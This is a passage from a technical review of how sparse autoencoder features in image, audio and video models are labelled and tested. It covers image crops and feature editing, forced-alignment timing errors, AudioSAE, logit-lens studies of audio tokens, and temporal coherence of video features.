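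With the inactive patches covered, the number fell from 125 to 23. But covering or cropping the picture can cause the opposite error. A labeller that saw only the active patches of Han and colleagues' "Despair" feature, and not the spilled pills, would probably call it "floor". It is sensible to label each feature twice, once from the crops and once from the whole images, and to investigate any disagreement.

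In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) gave language models captions instead of images. A captioning model describes each cell of a grid laid over the image. One language model receives the captions and activations for five top-activating images and proposes a concept. A language model then predicts the activation in each cell of five other top-activating images and five random ones, using the concept and the captions. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

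Because this score includes random images and cells without activation, it penalises names that are too broad. However, each caption covers only one cell, so the method may miss features that depend on what surrounds the cell. The researchers also note that grid size strongly affects the explanations. They checked the score in a user study and found that the usual measures of SAE quality did not correlate with the score or with one another. One of these was the monosemanticity score, which measures how alike a feature's top images are.

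### What the strongest examples leave out

If a feature is active on 20,000 patches, a list of the 50 where it is strongest shows only 0.25% of them. The rest could be weaker cases of the same thing or something unrelated.

Even the patches that activate a feature most strongly can show different things. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE on a convolutional network that classifies aircraft, and inspected the top 50 patches for many features. The network's last stage has only a 7 × 7 grid, so each patch is large. One feature responded mainly to rear landing gear but also to the area around the engines, and only on Boeing 737s. Someone who saw a few wheel crops without the aircraft types would probably call it "landing gear" and miss that it was limited to 737s.

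Two features can also share nearly the same top patches and represent different properties of them. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found pairs of this kind in fine-grained categories such as bird species, where one feature might represent whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. Activation maps can't separate such features, because the maps are almost identical. Gu and colleagues therefore edited one feature at a time and turned the result back into a picture. For a chosen patch p, the edit is

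h′_p = h_p + (γ − 1) z_k(p) w_k

where z_k(p) is the feature's activation, w_k is its decoder vector, and γ sets the strength. With γ = 1 nothing changes, with γ = 0 the edit removes the feature's contribution, and with larger values it strengthens it. The researchers edit only the smallest set of patches that holds 80 percent of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. A decoder trained to rebuild images from patch tokens then shows what changed.

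To compare kinds of evidence, they gave GPT-5.6-Terra a feature's explanation and two new images, and had it predict which image activated the feature more. The two images were similar overall but differed strongly in the feature's activation. Guessing would be right half the time. For features of the image model DINOv3, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Evidence | Bird photos (NABirds) | ImageNet |
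|---|---|---|
| Written description only | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| Top images and edited pictures | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of picture | 74.8 | 76.2 |

Adding images with low activation helped most and takes almost no extra effort. Edited images helped further on birds but slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet. Gu and colleagues had excluded features with more than 20 percent of their activation on the background, so the test leaves out many of the features that are hardest to interpret from a map.

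*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses top patches to search for features in diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise from a grid of tokens. For each feature, it finds the most active token in each of many generated images and crops the picture around it. It keeps the 64 crops with the highest activations and excludes features with fewer than 64. An image–text model, SigLIP 2, turns the crops into vectors, and a weighted average of these represents the feature. A user can then type "red dress" and retrieve the feature whose average is closest to the text.

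Taking one crop per image stops a single picture from dominating the evidence, but it also hides whether the feature was active in one place or many. The minimum of 64 images can also exclude most of a dictionary's features. One of the 150 SAEs that Xu and colleagues trained explained 99.97 percent of the variance in its input, but only 0.5 percent of the features they sampled from it had enough crops.

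### Editing features at labelled places

A map becomes more informative when researchers change the feature and measure the effect on the model's output. Stevens and colleagues did this with their linear classifier, which labels each patch of a scene. A user selects some patches, such as those showing sand, and the software finds the features most active there and shows example images for each. The researchers then suppress the chosen feature, add back the part of each vector that the SAE did not reconstruct, and run the rest of the model.

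Suppressing a "sand" feature made the classifier relabel the sandy patches as earth or water and left the labels in the rest of the scene almost unchanged. Suppressing a "car" feature removed the cars, and also a van, from the labels. In a bird classifier built on CLIP, suppressing "blue feathers" changed the prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

In the sand example, the user's selection served only to find the feature. The researchers then suppressed the feature in every patch, so the result doesn't show that the selected patches alone were responsible. If suppression means setting the activation to zero, it does nothing at patches where the activation was already zero. Much of the scene would then stay the same regardless, so the unchanged labels elsewhere wouldn't prove that the feature is independent of other concepts. These experiments are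 individual examples, without an overall success rate.

Xu and colleagues ran a larger test, with 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. They outlined the object with a segmentation model and added the retrieved feature's decoder vector only to the tokens inside the outline. They measured success by the increase in SigLIP 2's match between that region and the requested text. The best SAEs achieved up to 86 percent of the gain from a reference method that had access to the model's activations for the target image.

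Subtracting the text vector for "dress" from the one for "red dress" before the search improved the result, because the search then favoured features for the colour over features for the garment. On one generator, the average gain rose from 0.0218 to 0.0306. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since Xu and colleagues chose the best edit strength for each case and used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the results. Features with a larger effect on the target didn't consistently leave the rest of the image unchanged. Crops can therefore help find a feature with the desired effect, but they don't show how much else in the image it will change.

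### Labels and causes

Even a high IoU doesn't show that the labelled object activates the feature. Most photographs of boats also show water, and attention can carry information about the water to the patches showing the boat. A feature that responds to open water could therefore be active mainly on boats and score well against their outlines. More photographs of boats at sea wouldn't reveal the mistake, but photographs of boats on trailers, or of boats with the water edited out, might.

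In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested how often matches between features and human labels hold up when images are edited. They worked with vectors for whole images, so their features have no maps. They first matched features to labels by checking which features were active in the images that had each label. Then they used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as the same bird with a plain or spotted breast, or the same street with or without cars. If a matched feature represents spots, it should switch on when the spots appear.

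For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors for bird photos, the match with labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to image edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more features to choose from, and some will match the labels by responding to things that usually accompany the attribute. On everyday scenes with one kind of object removed, SAEs with better matches did not generally respond better to the edits. When Klotz and colleagues matched each label to a single feature, SAEs with better matches tended to respond worse.

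## Comparing audio features with time-aligned labels

Researchers can test audio features in a similar way, with intervals of time in place of outlines. Turning a feature's activation curve into intervals takes four steps:

1. Choose a threshold and mark every frame where the activation exceeds it.
2. Join neighbouring marked frames into intervals.
3. Fill gaps and drop intervals that are too short to be plausible.
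4. Convert the frame numbers to times, and compare the intervals with labels that give the start and end of each sound.

Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 2.1, 3.4, 0, 2.8 and 0.1 in six successive 20-millisecond frames. A threshold of 0.5 gives one interval of 40 milliseconds and another of 20 milliseconds. Filling one-frame gaps joins them into one interval of 80 milliseconds. The gap might be real, or TopK selection might have caused it. The choice of threshold and whether to fill gaps can change the score a lot, so it is best to settle both on one set of recordings and score the feature on another.

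### How much a one-frame error costs

Take a speech sound that lasts 70 milliseconds, from 1,000 to 1,070, and a model with one frame every 20 milliseconds. Frames 50 to 53, counted from 0, cover 1,000 to 1,080. (This treats each frame as its 20-millisecond step, although its source region is wider.) Small errors in the feature's timing or in the label change the overlap considerably:

| Active frames | Label | Shared (ms) | Covered together (ms) | IoU |
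|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–53 | Correct | 70 | 80 | 0.88 |
| 49–52 | Correct | 60 | 90 | 0.67 |
| 51–54 | Correct | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 50–53 | 10 ms early | 60 | 90 | 0.67 |
| 50–53 | 20 ms early | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 51–54 | 20 ms early | 30 | 120 | 0.25 |

A label 10 milliseconds late would still give 0.88, so the effect of a timing error also depends on where the sound falls on the frame grid.

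Longer sounds are more forgiving. If two intervals both have length L and one starts d later than the other, their IoU is (L − d)/(L + d). A shift of 20 milliseconds gives 0.56 for a 70-millisecond sound but 0.90 for a word of 369 milliseconds. That was the average word length in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023), which converts a time t to a frame number with

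f = ⌈(t / 𝒯) × T⌉

where 𝒯 is the length of the recording, T is its number of frames, and the brackets mean rounding up. This formula counts frames from 1. Software that counts from 0 has to subtract one, or every label moves by a frame. The mistake would hardly show in a test on words, but it could ruin a test on single speech sounds.

### Forced alignment and its errors

Marking the boundaries of sounds by listening and looking at a spectrogram is slow, so most timed speech labels come from *forced alignment*, in which software fits a known transcript to a recording. The most widely used program is the Montreal Forced Aligner (MFA). It uses a pronunciation dictionary to turn the transcript into a sequence of phones, which are individual speech sounds, and an acoustic model to score how well each 10-millisecond slice of the recording fits each phone. It then searches for the best way to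 divide the recording among the phones in order.

*Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues, 2026) reports average boundary errors below 15 milliseconds on English, Japanese and Korean speech. *FA-Bench* (Chu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the Montreal Forced Aligner's boundaries with boundaries marked by hand. The average error for phones was 11.6 milliseconds on read sentences and 15.3 on conversations. With added noise, music, background voices or echo, the error rose to 17.0 milliseconds on read sentences and 26.1 on conversations.

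Such figures depend on how the test is set up. *FuseAlign* (2026) attributes differences between its MFA results and those of McAuliffe and colleagues to how each study split the recordings, which speech it kept, which MFA model it used and which boundaries it scored.

Human labels aren't exact either. Zolkepli (2026), in *Where Words Begin and End*, cites a study in which four people labelled the same conversations and only 79 percent of their phone boundaries fell within 20 milliseconds of each other. So in a model with 20-millisecond frames, a feature that misses a phone boundary by one frame may be as accurate as a second human labeller.

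An aligner can also label the wrong sounds, because it matches the audio to dictionary pronunciations and people often drop or change sounds when they talk. Chu and colleagues found that the dictionary form differed from what the speaker said for 58.7 percent of the words in the conversations. If a speaker drops the "t" in "just now", the aligner may still assign an interval to it, and a feature for "t" that correctly stays inactive there would count as a miss.

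Labelling conventions also affect the comparison. A "p" or "t" starts with a short silence while the mouth is closed, followed by a burst of air. The labels in TIMIT, a standard collection of read sentences, count the silence as part of the sound, so a feature that is active only on the burst would appear to start late. Chu and colleagues treat the silence separately in their reported scores, so the same feature could score better there.

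Changing an audio file can shift the whole recording in time. Zolkepli measured a delay of 138 milliseconds, almost seven frames, after converting telephone-rate recordings to MP3 and back. If the labels come from the original file and the features from the converted one, every activation will appear late.

### Recognisers that put words at the wrong time

Speech recognisers can also supply word times, but their training often does little to make those times accurate. Many use *connectionist temporal classification* (CTC). A CTC model outputs a character or a "blank" for each frame, and the training loss depends on whether the characters come out in the right order but doesn't require each one to last as long as its sound. The model usually outputs a brief spike for each character, with blanks in between. *Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?* (2021) gives the example of 100 frames in which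 a single "a" has 49 blanks before it and 50 after.

Zolkepli measured how much the CTC model MMS-300M shortens words, using 11,025 words. In a typical word, 67 percent of the frames were blank. The first character came a median of 33 milliseconds after the word's true start, and the last ended a median of 26 milliseconds before its true end. Together, these errors would shorten a 369-millisecond word to 310 milliseconds and a 100-millisecond word to 41.

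In published collections of Malaysian speech with labels from this model, 44 to 54 percent of word boundaries had a gap of at least 0.1 seconds. Most of these gaps fell in the middle of speech. A feature that detected real pauses would score badly against such labels. To get better labels, Zolkepli fine-tuned Whisper on 47 hours of human-marked boundaries in 87 languages. This brought the average word-boundary error on TIMIT down to 11.6 milliseconds, compared with 18.2 milliseconds for the best earlier system.

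A recogniser's word times can also be off by a constant amount. Chu and colleagues found that Whisper's own word times were about 150 milliseconds early at both the start and the end of words. Checking only the durations would miss this error, because they were nearly right.

### Frames that drift from their own time

A more serious possibility is that the model itself moves information to other frames, in which case even perfect labels would not match the features. The effective-context measurements for HuBERT are evidence against a large displacement in that model, since each vector depended most on the audio at its own moment. However, *The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension* (2024) describes a speech recogniser whose encoder reversed the whole sequence, so that the vectors for the start of a recording came at the end.

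Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026), in *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, have since measured displacement in many more models. They found word times in two ways: from the model's output or attention at each frame, and by tracing each word back to the input with gradients. These are the average errors on conversations, in milliseconds, with positive numbers meaning late:

| Model | Start, from frames | End, from frames | Start, traced to input | End, traced to input |
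|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMS-FA (CTC) | +47 | −14 | −93 | −91 |
| FastConformer (streaming CTC) | +415 | +310 | −62 | −97 |
| Emformer (streaming) | +484 | +308 | +67 | +32 |
| Whisper-base | −38 | −19 | +4 | −4 |

Streaming recognisers transcribe speech as it arrives, and these two produced the output for a word 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the sound. Tracing the output back to the input removed most of the delay, which suggests that the frames are late rather than the labels. A feature from a late layer of such a model could therefore be active well after the sound that caused it. For Whisper-base, the average displacement was within two frames, but early and late errors can cancel in an average. The typical absolute error was 62 milliseconds using the frames and 75 using the gradients.

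These measurements concern words in the model's output. A single feature in a middle layer could have a different delay, which researchers would have to measure separately.

### AudioSAE

*AudioSAE* is the broadest study of speech features so far. Its SAEs for the twelve encoder layers of Whisper and HuBERT each have 6,144 features, eight times the length of the models' vectors. Training batches averaged 45 percent music, 40 percent speech and 15 percent other sounds.

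The SAEs use BatchTopK with k set to 50, which keeps the 50 × n strongest activations across n frames rather than the 50 strongest in each frame. One frame can therefore have 80 active features and another 20, which is sensible because some moments contain more than others. But if the selection runs over a whole recording, a busy passage can switch off a weak feature elsewhere, changing the interval in which that feature is active even though the vector there is the same.

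To test whether the features are stable, the researchers trained a second SAE from a different random start. They counted two features as the same if the frames where they were active had an IoU above 0.5. For HuBERT on read speech, 4,295 of the 6,144 features had a match at layer 10 and 3,164 at layer 12, but only 419 at layer 1. The later features are therefore fairly repeatable within one model, while the early ones depend heavily on the SAE's training run. Only 180 of HuBERT's layer-12 features had a match in Whisper.

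*AudioSAE* reports both the share of frames in which a feature is active and the share of recordings in which it is active at least once. These can be very different. A ten-second recording has 500 frames, so a feature active in a random 1 percent of frames would appear in over 99 percent of such recordings. Most features in the study were active in fewer than 10 percent of frames, but the share of recordings in which they were active ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

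Counting by recording and counting by frame can show opposite trends. Between layers 6 and 7 of Whisper, the proportion of features specialised for speech fell sharply by recording but rose from about 2 to 3.5 percent by frame. Only the frame counts give information about where in a recording a feature is active.

Two features at layer 11 of HuBERT seem to mark the start and end of speech. *AudioSAE* averages one-second spectrograms centred on the frames where each feature is active. Most of the energy comes after the centre for feature 3249, as expected for the start of speech, and before it for feature 3081. Plots against a waveform show the same pattern, but the paper doesn't report how many milliseconds the features are from the true boundaries. The signed distance to the nearest labelled boundary would be a more useful score than IoU, which works poorly for single points in time.

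The researchers also looked for single features that separate sounds with a given label from the rest. For each feature, they tried thresholds in steps of 0.1 and calculated the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases detected). The best feature for whispering, at layer 4 of HuBERT, had an F1 score of 0.6, which could mean 60 percent precision and 60 percent recall, or full recall with 43 percent precision.

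The score is also probably a little too high, because it is the best result from many features and thresholds. The search also found features for laughter, sighs and sneezing, but no reliable ones for breathing or animal sounds.

The researchers separately tested whether the features identify phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words. They assigned a phoneme to a feature if MFA labeled more than half of the feature's active frames with that phoneme. Then, on 1,000 test recordings, they counted a frame as correct if at least one active feature was assigned the right phoneme. Accuracy at the last layer was 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT.

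This rule is very lenient because an average frame has about 50 active features before the test applies its threshold, and the rule does not penalize wrong labels. *AudioSAE* gives no chance baseline. As a rough estimate, if 20 active features had labels drawn at random from 39 phonemes, at least one would match in 1 − (38/39)²⁰ ≈ 41 percent of frames. With 50 such features, the figure would be 73 percent.

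The real labels are better than random, since each was right on more than half of its feature's active frames when the researchers assigned it. But labels this accurate also make a high score easy to reach. Suppose three labelled features are active in a frame, each is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. At least one is then right in 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94 percent of frames. Features that are individually unreliable could therefore still produce an accuracy of 0.92. A stricter test would combine the active features into one prediction per frame and compare its accuracy with the accuracy after shuffling the labels among the features.

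Other results suggest that information about speech sounds is spread over many features. In recordings of people saying letters, one or two features were enough to recognise a vowel, but the researchers had to delete 1,152 features, or 19 percent of the dictionary, to remove nearly all information about the letter "A". So the interval attributed to one feature may cover only some of the frames in which the model represents the vowel.

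*AudioSAE* also compared features with brain activity in 19 people listening to audiobooks. About 1 percent of the Whisper features tested and 1.5 percent of the HuBERT features correlated with the signal from one electrode. Some correlated with almost no delay, although the brain needs time to process sound. The paper suggests that such a feature may be active only near the end of a sound or word, since both models have access to the audio before and after each moment. If so, the interval would correctly mark when the feature is active but would start later than the sound does.

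### Sounds without a clear interval

Timed labels work best when one sound occurs at a time and has clear edges. Much of audio isn't like that.

When sounds overlap, such as a dog barking during a piano recording, they share the same frames, because each Whisper or HuBERT frame covers all frequencies. A feature for the bark and a feature for the piano notes under it could then have identical intervals. Testing the features on recordings of each sound alone, and on mixes of those recordings, can distinguish them. Averaged spectrograms can also help by showing which frequencies are usually present when a feature is active.

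Speech sounds blend into their neighbours. In "soon", the lips are already rounded for the vowel during the "s". So a feature for rounded vowels could reasonably activate before the labelled vowel starts, and a strict comparison would count this as an error. Blending also makes alignment harder, and MFA handles it by modelling each phone in the context of the phones around it.

Some properties don't belong to a particular interval. An accent affects vowels, rhythm and intonation throughout a recording, and *AudioSAE* had to remove about 2,000 features to erase it. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids the question of timing by training its SAE on one vector per utterance. In a follow-up with the same main title, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the individual frames of five neural audio codecs. They chose the 30 features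 that were active more often for one group of speakers than another, such as women and men.

Changing these features only in frames where they were already active strongly shifted a classifier's prediction of the speaker's gender towards the other group. Changing random features had little effect. Accent and age were harder to control, and the edits generally made the speech less intelligible. The features are clearly related to the speaker's voice, but the labels apply to whole recordings, so we can't tell from them whether a feature is active at the right moments.

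Automatic labelling can mislabel features that respond to short sounds. *AudioSAE* joins a feature's active frames into two-second chunks, uses a captioning model to describe them, and merges the descriptions with GPT-4o mini. This worked for "birds chirping" and "ringing alarms", but a feature for the sound "ba" was labelled "a man is speaking" because the captioning model was trained mainly on music and environmental sounds. Joining fragments also removes their context. If a feature is active on one vowel, the chunk contains many people making the same brief sound, which the captioning model may describe as a conversation.

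In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) faced the same difficulty with MusicGen, which generates music in steps of about 20 milliseconds, too short for a listener to interpret. They therefore averaged each feature's activation over a whole clip, usually ten seconds long, and labelled the feature from the ten clips with the highest averages. They kept features active in 1 to 25 percent of clips, which left 4,697 across all their SAEs. Some had familiar names, such as "taiko drums", while others were harder to categorize, such as a single instrument playing a single note.

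The labels describe whole clips, so "taiko drums" could mean the drum strikes or a style of music that includes them. The upper limit of 25 percent may have removed features for brief but common events, such as the start of a note. Adding features to the model during generation audibly changed the music, but this doesn't show when the features occur within a clip. For 50 of the most responsive features, listeners picked the edited clip as the best match for the feature's examples in 66 of 100 trials, compared with about 33 expected from guessing.

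Some properties don't need human labels because software can measure them at every moment. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) measured pitch, loudness and brightness this way, then trained linear classifiers to predict them from the SAE features of three audio compression models. The classifiers placed pitch in one of 66 classes with 75 to 87 percent accuracy. Accuracy for brightness was lower, at 17 to 46 percent, even though it had only 20 classes. Software measurement is a good way to get many precise labels, but each classifier combines all the features, so its accuracy doesn't show that any single feature tracks pitch.

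### Audio tokens inside language models

Audio–language models receive audio tokens alongside text, so researchers can also use the *logit lens* to read what an audio token contains. This method applies the model's final output step to a vector from a middle layer and lists the most likely words. It requires no labels or extra training, but researchers still need forced alignment to know which word a speaker was saying at that token.

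*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) used this method on models that process both speech and text. It counted a word as found if the word was among the ten most likely at one or more tokens in its interval. This rule resembles the lenient phoneme test, but chance matches are much rarer because the vocabulary is far larger than a list of phonemes. The median word covered six tokens, yet in 82.2 percent of successful cases the word was readable at no more than two. A feature for a word might therefore be correct even if it is active in only a third of the word's interval, because the low overlap would reflect how the model stores words.

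The first token of a word was often too early, probably because the model had not yet received enough of the sound. In other cases, the model predicts a word from context before it is spoken. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) applied the logit lens to a model while it was listening. When the speaker said "their", the middle layers already gave "pro" as a likely word, and the next word was "pros". In a comparison with timed labels, this would count as an activation in the wrong place.

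Other studies show that words are present without locating them in time. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) counts how many of the words read from a layer occur anywhere in the transcript. The highest share was 34 percent for Ultravox and 23 percent for Qwen2-Audio. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) takes the best result for a word over all audio tokens and a range of layers. It also tests whether the model uses these tokens by copying their vectors from a normal run into a run with the sound blanked out. Because it copies the vectors for all the audio tokens together, the test can't show which moment mattered.

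*Causal tracing* can be more specific. Researchers damage the input, restore the original vector at one place, and measure how much this recovers the correct answer. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) applies this method to a model completing spoken statements of fact. In the audio encoder, the strongest effects came from restoring vectors at the first word of the sentence's subject, followed by the subject's last word, mostly in layers 25 to 31.

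Later in the model, information about the sound has moved to text tokens, which have no interval in the recording, so the most important token may not be an audio token. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) found the largest recovery at the last token before the answer and, in some cases, a second peak at the word in the written question that named what to listen for.

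*Direct or Mediated?* (2026) describes a way to separate the possible routes from audio to answer by blocking attention over a few layers at a time. One test blocks attention from the answer to the audio tokens, another from the written prompt to the audio tokens, and a third from the answer to the prompt. If only the first causes errors, the information probably reaches the answer directly from the audio tokens, and the timing of features at those tokens is relevant to the answer. If the other two cause the errors, researchers also need to examine features at the text tokens.

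## Following features across video frames

A feature that represents an object in a video should follow the object as it moves across the fixed grid of tokens. Suppose a ball crosses the picture at 4 pixels per frame and the model uses 16-pixel patches. The ball's centre enters a new patch every four frames, so a feature that represents the ball correctly has to switch off at one token and on at the next. Someone watching only one token would see the feature activate briefly and then stop.

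A claim such as "this feature is active from second 2 to second 5" can refer to a *fixed position*, a *moving region* or an *event*. A fixed position is one patch of the grid followed over time. A moving region is a set of tokens that changes from frame to frame as it follows an object. An event, such as a cup falling off a table, has a start and an end but often no clear outline. Testing a claim about a moving region requires an outline of the object in every frame, while testing a claim about an event requires its start and end times. A feature for a ball could match the ball's outline perfectly without showing when someone threw it.

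### Grouping activations into moving regions

Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, presented the first method for finding moving regions in video transformers without labels. The method, VTCD, came before SAEs for video and uses clusters of activations instead:

1. Run 30 videos through the model and record the attention keys in every head of every layer.
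2. Within each video, group neighbouring tokens with similar keys into about 12 connected regions of space and time, and average the keys in each region.
3. Cluster these averages across all the videos. Each cluster is a "concept", and its map in a video consists of the regions that belong to it.
4. Rank the concepts by their effect on the model's output.

Kowal and colleagues call the regions tubelets. A tubelet's borders depend on the activations, so it can follow an object across the grid, unlike the fixed blocks of pixels that many video models use as tokens.

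The ranking step is harder than it looks. Removing one concept barely changes the output, because other attention heads hold similar information. Kowal and colleagues therefore remove large random sets of concepts from all layers at once and repeat this thousands of times. The importance of concept i over K runs is

s_i = (1/K) × Σ (D₀ − D_k), summed over the runs k that removed concept i

where D₀ is the model's normal performance and D_k is its performance in run k. The other concepts removed alongside concept i vary from run to run, so their effects tend to average out.

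Kowal and colleagues focused on a version of VideoMAE trained to classify actions and on TCOW, a model that tracks objects even when they are hidden. Concepts in the early layers mostly marked fixed positions. In the middle layers they followed individual objects, and in the deep layers some responded to events. For the action "dropping something into something", VideoMAE's most important concept covered the object until the drop, then both the object and its container.

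In TCOW, the best concept for containers had an IoU of 73.8 percent with the true outline, close to the 78.2 percent for TCOW's own output. For the tracked object, the figures were 19.2 and 36.8 percent. These are the best matches among many concepts, so a typical concept would score lower. The clustering also forces each region to be connected, so some of the smooth movement on the maps comes from the method. It cannot easily capture concepts scattered across the picture.

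Removing the lowest-ranked third of VideoMAE's attention heads raised accuracy on six kinds of spill from 37.1 to 41.4 percent. This is good evidence for the ranking, though it doesn't test the maps. Kowal and colleagues looked for sets of concepts that four models shared, and kept only those with an overlap above 15 percent. The 40 sets they found had an average overlap of 17.1 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for all possible sets. This difference is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the selection guaranteed an average above 15 percent.

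Progress after VTCD was slow. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) attributed this to computing costs and a lack of tools, and released a toolkit that supports two video models.

### Why sparse features flicker

Dokme and Vishwanath carried out the first systematic study of SAEs on video models. They trained TopK SAEs with 6,144 features and k = 64 on the final layers of DINOv2 and VideoMAE. Most experiments used 10,000 clips from Something-Something v2, a dataset of people handling objects, with action labels such as "Pushing [something] from left to right". The standard SAE's training did not link a patch to the same patch in the next frame.

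*Temporal coherence* can be measured as the average correlation between a feature's activation in one frame and in the next. It was 0.435 for DINOv2's original vectors and 0.277 for the SAE features, a fall of 36 percent, and 95 percent of the SAE features were below 0.3. For example, a feature for a hand pushing an object might be active in frame 3, inactive in frame 4 and active again in frame 6.

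Dokme and Vishwanath attribute the fall to TopK selection. An SAE with three features and k = 2 shows how this can happen:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1, before selection | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Frame 2, before selection | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Frame 1, after selection | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Frame 2, after selection | 0.90 | 0 | 0.51 |

B and C each change by only 0.01, but B disappears from the second frame and C appears from nowhere. The cosine similarity between the two frames falls from over 0.999 before selection to 0.76 after it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

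The swap is real, but it may not explain the whole fall in correlation, because rarely active features tend to have low correlations anyway. For one token over 16 frames, a feature that is active at a constant level in four consecutive frames and zero in the others has a frame-to-frame correlation of 0.65. A feature that is active in only one frame has a correlation of −0.07, even if a fast object did cross that patch in a single frame. DINOv2's original vectors don't have this problem because their entries are almost never exactly zero.

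It is still unclear how much of the incoherence comes from TopK in particular. A fair test would compare TopK with a smoother kind of selection at the same number of active features. Dokme and Vishwanath tried two smoother functions, but even the best setting used about 20 active features instead of 64, and its reconstruction was worse than using the average vector.

### Training features to persist

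The remedy they tested comes from work on language models. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) reasoned that the topic of a passage changes slowly while grammar changes with every word. They therefore added a training loss that makes features similar on neighbouring tokens, but applied it to only 20 percent of the dictionary and left the rest free to change.

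Dokme and Vishwanath pair each patch with the same position in the next frame. The loss for patch p is

−log [ exp(s_pp / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_pj / τ) ]

where s_pj is the cosine similarity between the SAE activations at patch p in one frame and at patch j in the next. The sum runs over all the patches in the training batch, including those from other clips, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates the pair from the rest. Without these other patches, the SAE could minimise the loss by giving every patch the same activations.

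Suppose the only other patch has a similarity of 0.5, and τ is 0.1, the study's default. If the paired patches have a similarity of 1, the loss is 0.007. The swap in the three-feature example lowers the similarity to 0.76 and raises the loss to about 0.07, so training now discourages the swap.

A weight λ sets how much this loss counts against reconstruction. The study also combined it with *Matryoshka* grouping, in which the first 20 percent of the features have to reconstruct the vector reasonably well by themselves. To see how much information about the action survived, the researchers trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the features. These are the results for DINOv2, where R² is the share of variance that the SAE reconstructs:

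| Version | R² | Coherence | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard SAE | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Standard SAE, running average | – | 0.280 | 7.1% |
| Contrastive loss | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Contrastive loss and grouping | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for coherence | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The last version is more coherent than DINOv2 itself, but it reconstructs much less of the vector than the standard SAE, leaving 72 percent of the variance unexplained. This is a serious drawback if a feature's activation map is meant to explain what DINOv2 represents.

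The running average, an obvious and simple fix, ruined the probe without making the features noticeably steadier. A version that gave more weight to the current frame lowered coherence to 0.210. Choosing the top features from those active in either the current or the previous frame lowered it to 0.150. This is odd, since averaging neighbouring frames normally makes them more alike. The comparison would be worth repeating before ruling out smoothing.

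Some of the gain from the contrastive loss may come from making features smoother in general. Another variant pairs patches in reading order, so nearly all of its pairs are neighbours within one frame. The only pair that crosses between frames joins the last patch of one to the first patch of the next. This variant's coherence was 0.306, slightly above the 0.299 of the version that pairs patches across time. But the loss cut probe accuracy from 11.3 to 2.4 percent at layer 7 of DINOv2, and it made little difference for VideoMAE.

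One test used written action descriptions to search for matching video clips. The correct clip ranked first 4.6 percent of the time with DINOv2's original vectors and 13.0 percent with the standard SAE. The contrastive loss raised this only to 13.1 percent, so coherence made little difference. The SAE's reconstruction, which has 768 entries like the original vectors, reached only 5.4 percent, so most of the improvement depended on using the SAE's 6,144 separate activations.

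### Removing ten features

Dokme and Vishwanath then set the features with the largest probe weights to zero, without retraining the probe. In the SAE with the contrastive loss, removing the top ten features cut accuracy from 20.2 to 10.9 percent, while removing ten random features had no effect. In the standard SAE, removing the top ten cut accuracy only from 19.1 to 18.1 percent. The contrastive loss had concentrated the information that the probe used into a few features.

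However, removing more features sometimes reduced accuracy less. Accuracy was 13.4 percent after removing 50 features and 16.1 percent after removing 100. The probe gives some features positive weights and others negative ones, so the effects of removing both kinds can partly cancel. Ranking features by weight therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing them together.

The experiment also shows only what the probe uses, because DINOv2 itself ran unchanged throughout.

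### The monosemanticity score

Many studies of visual SAEs, including this one, report the monosemanticity score, which is supposed to be high for features that represent one thing. It comes from Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. A separate image model acts as the judge and measures the similarity s_nm of every pair of images n and m. The score is the average similarity, weighted by how strongly the feature is active on both images:

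MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m, summed over all pairs with n ≠ m

where a_n is the feature's activation on image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs, but the reported scores, which reach 1.00, only fit a weighted average.)

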